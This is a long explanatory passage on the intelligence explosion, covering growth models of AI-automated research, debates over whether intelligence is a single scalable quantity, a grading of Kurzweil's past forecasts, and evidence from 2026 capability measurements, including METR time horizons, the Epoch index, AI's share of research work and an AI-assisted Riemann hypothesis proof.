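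The model contains a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links disappear.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. The blogger expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. The post rightly points out that Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on the past, when engineers usually had to develop a separate machine or program for each kind of work. But even 13% would be far outside historical experience, so growth can still become very fast even if weak links slow it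 a great deal.

The same argument applies inside an AI company. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If agents did 90% of the work in a research project instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the project would go only ten times faster. AI research may lose its weak links earlier than the wider economy because nearly all of it happens on computers.

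### Several loops at once

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a more explosive result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by connecting several kinds of research. Better software helps researchers design chips, and better chips run more software researchers. Both raise economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

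Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% in software and 0.5% in hardware, and a 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.6% in hardware and 0.5% in software. If only software improved, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, and the total would approach only 2.5% (1% + 0.6% + 0.36% and so on). When both improve together, the rounds get larger, because a 1% improvement in both leads to another 1.1% in both.

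In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each field, and the share of tasks that AI performs. Automating 13% of tasks in every field would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware. In a simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

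The 13% threshold assumes σ = 1, which rules out weak links. If machines became a million times as productive at 13% of tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise sixfold with σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, it could not rise by more than 15%, however productive the machines became. The six-year figure also leaves out bottlenecks, which Davidson and colleagues accept are an important part of the economics of AI. They add that when the loops are only just strong enough, output could take many decades to explode.

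They also show that growth can be explosive despite weak links if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their results are therefore closer to Jones and Tonetti's than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both models allow explosive growth, depending on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks. Historical data isn't enough to determine that rate for systems that learn many kinds of work at once.

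### A range of dates

Even if every bottleneck were overcome, the loop's timing would depend partly on luck. The results below come from Li and colleagues' model, in which improvements arrive at random. They all use Chan and colleagues' exponents and the same initial pace of progress.

| Size of each improvement | Average months to the explosion | Range covering 90% of cases | Chance within a year |
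|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Good and bad luck average out when progress consists of many small improvements, but if it consists of a few breakthroughs, its timing depends heavily on how soon the first ones come. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as one.

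Uncertainty about the growth exponent matters even more. The continuous version of the model explodes after about 17 months with p = 1.39, 14 years with p = 1.039, and 139 years with p = 1.0039. Because p might be only slightly above 1, the average wait can be infinite even for someone certain that an explosion will come. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a spread of values based on one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges for r. Given that r is above 1, half the waits are shorter than 17.3 months, but 15% are longer than five years. They stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts.

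Li and colleagues also agree with Ord about delays. If every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the research workforce, their model has no singularity for any value of r. With a three-month delay and r = 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better after another 6.4 months. Their proof doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements help researchers immediately.

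### Would anyone notice in time?

In Li and colleagues' model, an ideal observer can detect the acceleration months before the explosion if progress comes in small steps. Breakthroughs leave much less time. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs to see nine of them to limit the chance of error to 5%. The ninth arrives after 17 months on average, less than two months before the explosion. If each improvement is tenfold, the observer needs to see five and has about eight days left.

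Real observers would do worse than the ideal observer, partly because the ideal observer tests only once. Repeating the test after each improvement would raise more false alarms. Improvements are also hard to count. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, and a day later three had been removed because of a sign error.

Waiting for statistical proof could also leave too little time to act. Suppose a government needs twelve months to set up emergency measures and wants to be 95% sure of finishing before the explosion. If improvements come as doublings, it would have to start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, the expected time starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be late when full automation began.

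Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the growth equation. Returns that look high this year could fall next year, and slow growth could later speed up. He treats a measured acceleration as limited evidence for an explosion.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much AI systems contribute to their research and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, though they concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky". Ord suggests that governments could also require leading companies to report their generation times, both for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. If generation times shrank from six months to three and then to six weeks, the acceleration could continue. If they stayed at three months and each generation brought the same percentage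 gain, growth would settle into a faster exponential, although the past year's results would still look like an acceleration.

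## Is intelligence a single quantity that can keep growing?

Every growth curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. That quantity is clear for population or computing power but much less clear for intelligence, and some critics say intelligence has no such quantity.

### Squirrels, calculators and octopuses

In his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes people for picturing intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end and geniuses near the top. If that were right, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, but nobody has a measurement that does this. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that minds differ along many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is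 meaningless. He expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, but doubts that any will be better than people at everything, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another.

If intelligence has many dimensions, the ranking of two systems sometimes depends on how much each dimension counts. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in writing, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights the second is ahead, by 65 to 60. If mathematics counts double, the first is ahead, by 70 to 63. But a third system that scores 95 and 80 beats both, whatever the weights. Kelly's trade-offs are real for machines built with the same resources, but more resources can improve both scores. Machines have also transformed the economy even though, as Kelly points out, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task after 200 years of industry.

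François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2017, that intelligence exists only in relation to a problem and an environment. An octopus's intelligence is specialized for living as an octopus, he argued, and a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He added that most human ability sits outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem.

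Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including all those in which the past is no guide to the future. In the real world, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times will probably do so again. Yudkowsky uses coins to show that some methods are more general than others. The simplest always gives heads a 73% chance. Laplace's rule learns from experience, and after M heads and N tails it gives heads a chance of

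(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

A person can also spot patterns in the order of the flips. After 300 flips, they would give these chances that the next one is heads:

| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | about 73% | about 7% | about 33% |
| A person | about 73% | about 7% | almost 100% |

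Each predictor does roughly as well as the one before it where that one succeeds, and also succeeds in some cases where the earlier one fails. Yudkowsky says people are more general than octopuses in the same sense, and that this is why people have walked on the Moon.

This answers the theorem well but the point about environments less well. Yudkowsky's main example there is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. The rules of Go are the program's whole environment, and a computer can play games very quickly, but nobody can run clinical trials that fast. Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress.

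### Skill, or the ability to learn skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found, within days, reliable ways to win.

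Chollet accepts that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. He compares this to physical fitness. Good runners are often good swimmers, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. Mental ability is limited too, since people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. The correlation between human test scores therefore doesn't give us a scale that extends to machines.

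By Chollet's definition, a machine could gain skills faster every year without becoming more intelligent if all the gains came from extra data. The definition also implies a limit to intelligence, because no learner can work out a new task from no information. Intelligence in this sense is difficult to measure. Chollet built a set of visual puzzles called ARC to measure it, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that they may instead measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

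### An explosion like a growing city

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) agree with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions but still expect an explosion. They argue that earlier explosions came from new ways for minds to work together. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. The next explosion would come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

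They also cite their research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which produce something like a debate between several points of view as they work, although nobody trained them to. The researchers strengthened this behaviour and concluded that it explains the models' greater accuracy on hard problems.

The debate still happens inside one model, which a company can copy and improve as a unit, so it is weak evidence that no single system could pull ahead. Groups also aren't always smarter than their members. In a reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky notes that Kasparov once beat thousands of online players, led by four chess masters, who chose their moves together. In the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, the research workforce could be one mind or many. Evans and colleagues disagree with Good mainly about where the new intelligence would be and how to govern it.

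### A single scale with a top

It is possible to build one scale out of many abilities. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they score an agent by adding up its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and it can't exceed 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight.

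Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 3, 5 and 10. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that earns the full reward in the third environment and none in the others scores about 0.001. An agent that earns half the possible reward in all three scores 0.079, about 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. On this scale, an intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in scores towards an upper limit.

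Kelly's objection also applies to the choice of weights. K depends on the programming language, and a language with chess built in would describe chess in very few bits. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for reasonable languages, but a difference of 10 bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simple environments altogether. There is also no way to calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

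The argument for an explosion doesn't require a universal scale, though. Good's loop requires machines that keep getting better at designing machines, whether or not they can do unrelated tasks. It is harder to say how far those gains would carry over to other work. Ord calls the model used by Chan and colleagues a "labour explosion", because the quantity that grows in it is the efficiency of AI researchers.

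### Levels above the human

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the Legg-Hutter scale as a loose guide to what lies beyond human ability. Legg and Hutter are among the authors. The report describes three levels:

- **Human-level AGI** (artificial general intelligence) matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence** outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do.
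- **Universal AI** has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. No computer can run it, but better and better systems could approach it.

For the middle level, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. For 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of work within a year. The experts are limited to old technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

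Nobody could hold this contest, but it offers a way to compare people and machines by work and time, without a unit of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also expect abilities to be uneven, so the first system to reach the median human level at every task would already be far above it at many.

### One record, three curves

Even people who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent may disagree about how much more. Ord uses the example of chess, where a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Suppose a program starts at 2,000 and gains 50 points a year:

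| Year | Rating | Odds against a player rated 2,000 | Expected score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The expected score gives a third curve, which flattens out, although all three columns describe the same games.

Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of intelligence growing exponentially by any measure. That was wrong for chess, where computers' odds of beating a given opponent had been growing exponentially for decades. Chollet's claim that science makes "measurably linear" progress also has a measurement problem. He judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous fifty years, but physics has no unit of progress.

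Kurzweil told Kelly that AI gains levels of ability one at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. Whether he is right depends on how much more a mind can do with each extra level, and neither of them gave a figure for that.

### A harmless infinity

A badly chosen scale can even produce a singularity, as with Ord's mean time between failures. Suppose each task takes an hour, and a machine's error rate starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a month:

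| Month | Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows a hyperbola with p = 2. Someone who fitted a curve to it could correctly predict a singularity in month 10, when the machine would simply stop making mistakes at this kind of task.

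Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole, the first of its kind, which contained a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates. Ord gives the same warning about time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of task they can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task tested, but the system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

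### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If two measures can grow without limit only together, either both show a singularity or neither does. The curve A = 1/(1 − 0.1t) becomes infinite at year 10, and so does its natural logarithm, although the logarithm is only 13.8 when A reaches a million. This doesn't hold for reliability and time between failures, because time between failures can grow without limit while reliability can't exceed 100%.

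Whether growth is linear, exponential or faster does depend on the scale, and so does the growth exponent. If someone measures A^m instead of A, p becomes

1 + (p − 1)/m

so growth with p = 2 has p = 1.5 when we measure A². An estimate such as p = 1.39 therefore means little unless we know what A is.

The returns to research effort (r) have the same weakness. Measuring software quality as A² instead of A doubles r, but it also raises the threshold for acceleration from 1 to 2, because doubling A² no longer doubles the automated workforce. The usual threshold of 1 applies only if software quality is measured so that doubling it doubles the research labour.

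Comparisons of how long the same improvement takes don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If human researchers take three years to turn one AI system into a certain better one, and automated researchers do it in three months, the work is going twelve times as fast, whatever scores the two systems are given. Shrinking gaps in time between successive milestones are less reliable evidence of acceleration, because someone may have set the later milestones closer together.

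A contest between two research teams, one human without AI help and one automated, could therefore satisfy most people in this dispute. Both teams would start with the same model and the same chips, and try to raise the model to fixed levels in many separate abilities. To meet Chollet's objection, the tests would use tasks that neither team could prepare for, and limit the training data. Kelly would presumably want some tasks that require real experiments. If the automated team reached nearly every level in a tenth of the time, nobody would need to agree on how to weight the abilities or what units to measure them in. If it was faster only in coding and mathematics, Kelly's description would fit better.

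One contest would show only a speed-up. The organisers would have to repeat it with each new generation of automated researchers to see whether the automated team's lead over the human team was growing. The contest would also be limited to levels that the human team can reach in a reasonable time, so it might detect the start of an explosion but couldn't measure how far it went.

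## How dated predictions have fared, and where AI stood in late 2026

Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all gave years for their forecasts, and enough of those years have passed to judge the forecasts' accuracy. Their track record helps show how much weight the remaining dates deserve. Measurements of current AI systems are better evidence on the separate question of whether an intelligence explosion has already begun.

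### Good, Vinge and Moravec

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the twentieth century. In late 2026, more than 25 years after that deadline, no publicly known system met his definition. He gave odds, so a single miss, even by this much, doesn't discredit his reasoning.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. Greater-than-human intelligence didn't arrive before 2005. His main scenario for failure had computer hardware leveling off in the early 2000s, and that didn't happen either.

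Moravec's forecast was the narrowest and did best. Chip prices in 2023 were already close to what he had predicted for the 2020s. He cared about the date because he thought $1,000 would then buy enough computing to do a brain's work, but his estimate of how much computing that takes remains untested. Companies train the leading models on many thousands of chips, and no $1,000 computer does everything a person can do.

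### Kurzweil's lists for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's record is easier to grade because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for particular years. He reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

For a more independent check, Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the 2009 list into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, also graded them. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019. The last row below uses the results given in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, which total 101% because of rounding.

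| List and graders | True or mostly true | In between or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He argued that even 30% is far better than chance, because most of the predictions were more specific than a yes or no. That is probably right, but nobody worked out how many would come true by chance, or collected rival forecasts from 1999 for comparison. Some predictions were also easy. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated highest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The runner-up, which was more impressive, was that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption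 while databases recorded nearly everything they did.

Different people graded the two lists, so the drop from 42% to 24% is only a rough guide to how accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Still, Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts were clearly less accurate than his ten-year forecasts, and he published his date of 2045 forty years in advance.

### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Suppose a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right. A grader who scores the parts separately gives it 70% on average, but a grader who requires all three to be right passes it only 34% of the time. Kurzweil and Armstrong split the same book into 147 and 172 predictions. One volunteer complained about a forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, followed by the remark that local roads would still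 be mostly conventional. This became one false prediction and one true one on Armstrong's list, although the second was hardly a prediction. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, he might count one error where the volunteers count four.

Grades also depend on how people interpret a prediction's wording. Readers of Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil called a product "common" once anyone could buy it, while the volunteers expected to see people using it. The volunteers may also have been unaware of some recent technology, and Kurzweil may have thought new technology was more widespread than it was. Graders must also decide how late a correct prediction can be. One reader thought Kurzweil deserved credit for expecting solar power to become competitive around 2010, since Spain reached that point in 2012.

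Kurzweil also has a stake in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that his ventures depend on the credibility of his vision. They include Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. The volunteers' scores deserve more trust than his, although the gap between 42% and 30% for the same list shows how much they depend on judgement.

### Hardware, software and daily life

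Kurzweil's hardware forecasts got the direction right but the pace wrong, even though he based them on a measured curve. He predicted that in 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in that year's money would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos (2019), a blog, found that an expensive Apple desktop was about 1,000 times too slow. Graphics chips offer far more computing for the money than that desktop, but even at the best chip prices of 2023, $6,000 bought less than a twentieth of what he had predicted. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, as Kurzweil now estimates, the prediction should come true around 2029, ten years late. He had also expected carbon nanotube circuits to be widespread by 2019, but the industry still uses silicon.

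His software forecasts held up better. One reader of Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that speech recognition, automatic captions and translation apps had become good enough only in the previous few years. The language software of 1999 gave little reason to expect such progress. Kurzweil was also right that neural networks would be widely used, but wrong about genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a kind of artificial selection.

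His predictions about daily life did worst. He predicted that by 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could mistake them for someone in the room, and that a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the 2019 predictions false, all of them about virtual presence or touch. *The New Atlantis* reports that Alex Knapp, writing in *Forbes*, found most of the 2009 list wrong. It singles out the forecast that computing would bring continued economic expansion, since the world was in a deep recession in 2009.

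Two of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true temporarily in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person. The falling price of computing is a fair guide to what machines will be able to do, but it doesn't reliably predict how people will choose to use them. Kurzweil's forecast that people will connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s depends on both the technology and people's willingness to use it.

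### What the capability measures show

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR later changed its method, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%.

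In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and one more success or failure can change it a lot. Longer tasks are hard to add because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to time it. METR's estimates show that progress sped up around 2024, but because of this limit they don't show whether it sped up again in 2026.

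Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored about 126 on it, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has climbed by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year.

Ordinary growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency seems enough to explain that pace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. Together these would raise the index by 16 to 18 points a year,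 slightly more than it has actually risen. AI systems may already help to keep the algorithms improving, but the index shows no sign that they have sped up progress since 2024.

It gives no sign of a slowdown either. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100%. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, cited the drop in those gains from 16.1 points to 3.6, while spending on AI research had risen almost fivefold since 2020, as evidence that returns were falling.

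### How much of AI research AI does

AI companies publish figures that seem to show the improvement loop more directly. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make those ratings.

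A rise from 1% to 26% in about half a year is remarkable, but it doesn't mean research goes much faster. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the gain could be larger. In mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but as Li and colleagues point out, this counts how long the agents run, not how much useful research they do.

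Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI's help is strong enough for progress to speed up by itself, without any more people or chips. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

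To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

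The engineers' estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would pass it. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster, the threshold goes back up.

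Their conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself is the most reasonable reading of the numbers, but a change in one input could reverse it. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

### Two rejected papers

Most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve a score that a program can check, such as how fast a small model trains. Agents often beat human experts at this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the open-ended questions at the center of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

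One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. They also proposed ideas much like the human authors' first ideas.

Both agents showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half their model-use budget unspent. When automated reviewers found serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

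Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The AI had six days, while the original authors had spent months on their questions, and no human team was given the same six days for comparison. Companies have since released stronger models. Still, the graders' complaints about tiny datasets and unsupported conclusions don't look like matters of taste.

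These results are compatible with Anthropic's 26%. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving measurable targets. If most of it comes from improving measurable targets, agents with poor judgement could still speed up progress a great deal.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking AI result of 2026 was in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, a pattern that governs how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this conjecture he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

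According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. They used two independent tools to confirm that the proved theorem was actually the Riemann hypothesis, and separate programs to check the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof could be wrong only if all of those programs missed the same fault.

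The certification covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a generalised version for a wider family of functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize, which requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Claude's share of the work is also less certain than the proof. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He works for the company that sells Claude, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that the company had listed its shares the day before. But he also admits that he doesn't understand the whole argument, which he seems unlikely to have made up. The same article reports that an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis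 in October, so the result followed earlier progress by AI.

Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft proof on the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former adviser, Brian Conrad, found the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand.

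Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers that possibility and a more mundane one, that AI's ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the second possibility in their model, where "narrow" abilities improve quickly on tasks that computers can check while broader ones lag. Lean can immediately check whether a step in a proof is valid, but the agents in the NeurIPS test had no comparable way to find out that they were giving up on a good idea too early.

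The narrow case still matters for self-improvement, because much of the work to make AI more efficient is also mathematical and easy to check. If the ability behind the proof carries over to that work, AI progress should speed up in 2027.

### Has the singularity begun?

Some prominent people say the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity. Both men raise money on the promise of AI, though their claims could still be true.

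By Kurzweil's definition they are early, since nobody has merged with a machine and become millions of times more intelligent.

The evidence doesn't show an intelligence explosion either. The capabilities index has risen at about the same rate since 2024, and according to the best available calculation, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. In May 2026, when no AI system could yet build its own successor, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that one would be able to by the end of 2028.

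Vinge's limit on foresight is harder to apply. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person fully understands is a small example of what he had in mind, though people could still check it and may come to understand it. Outside mathematics, people could still identify what AI agents did wrong in 2026.

The claim is true only in the loose sense that technology is changing quickly and the results are hard to predict. Henry Adams could have said the same in 1909. Altman's essay is more modest than its title. He describes researchers using AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and the evidence from 2026 supports that description.

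Altman makes a stronger claim when he compares the present to an event horizon. A traveller who falls into a large black hole notices nothing at the horizon, but can't turn back after crossing it. If Altman means that nobody can stop the process any more, steady progress on the capabilities index doesn't refute him. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt that claim. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a loop that needs more chips also needs data centres to house them.
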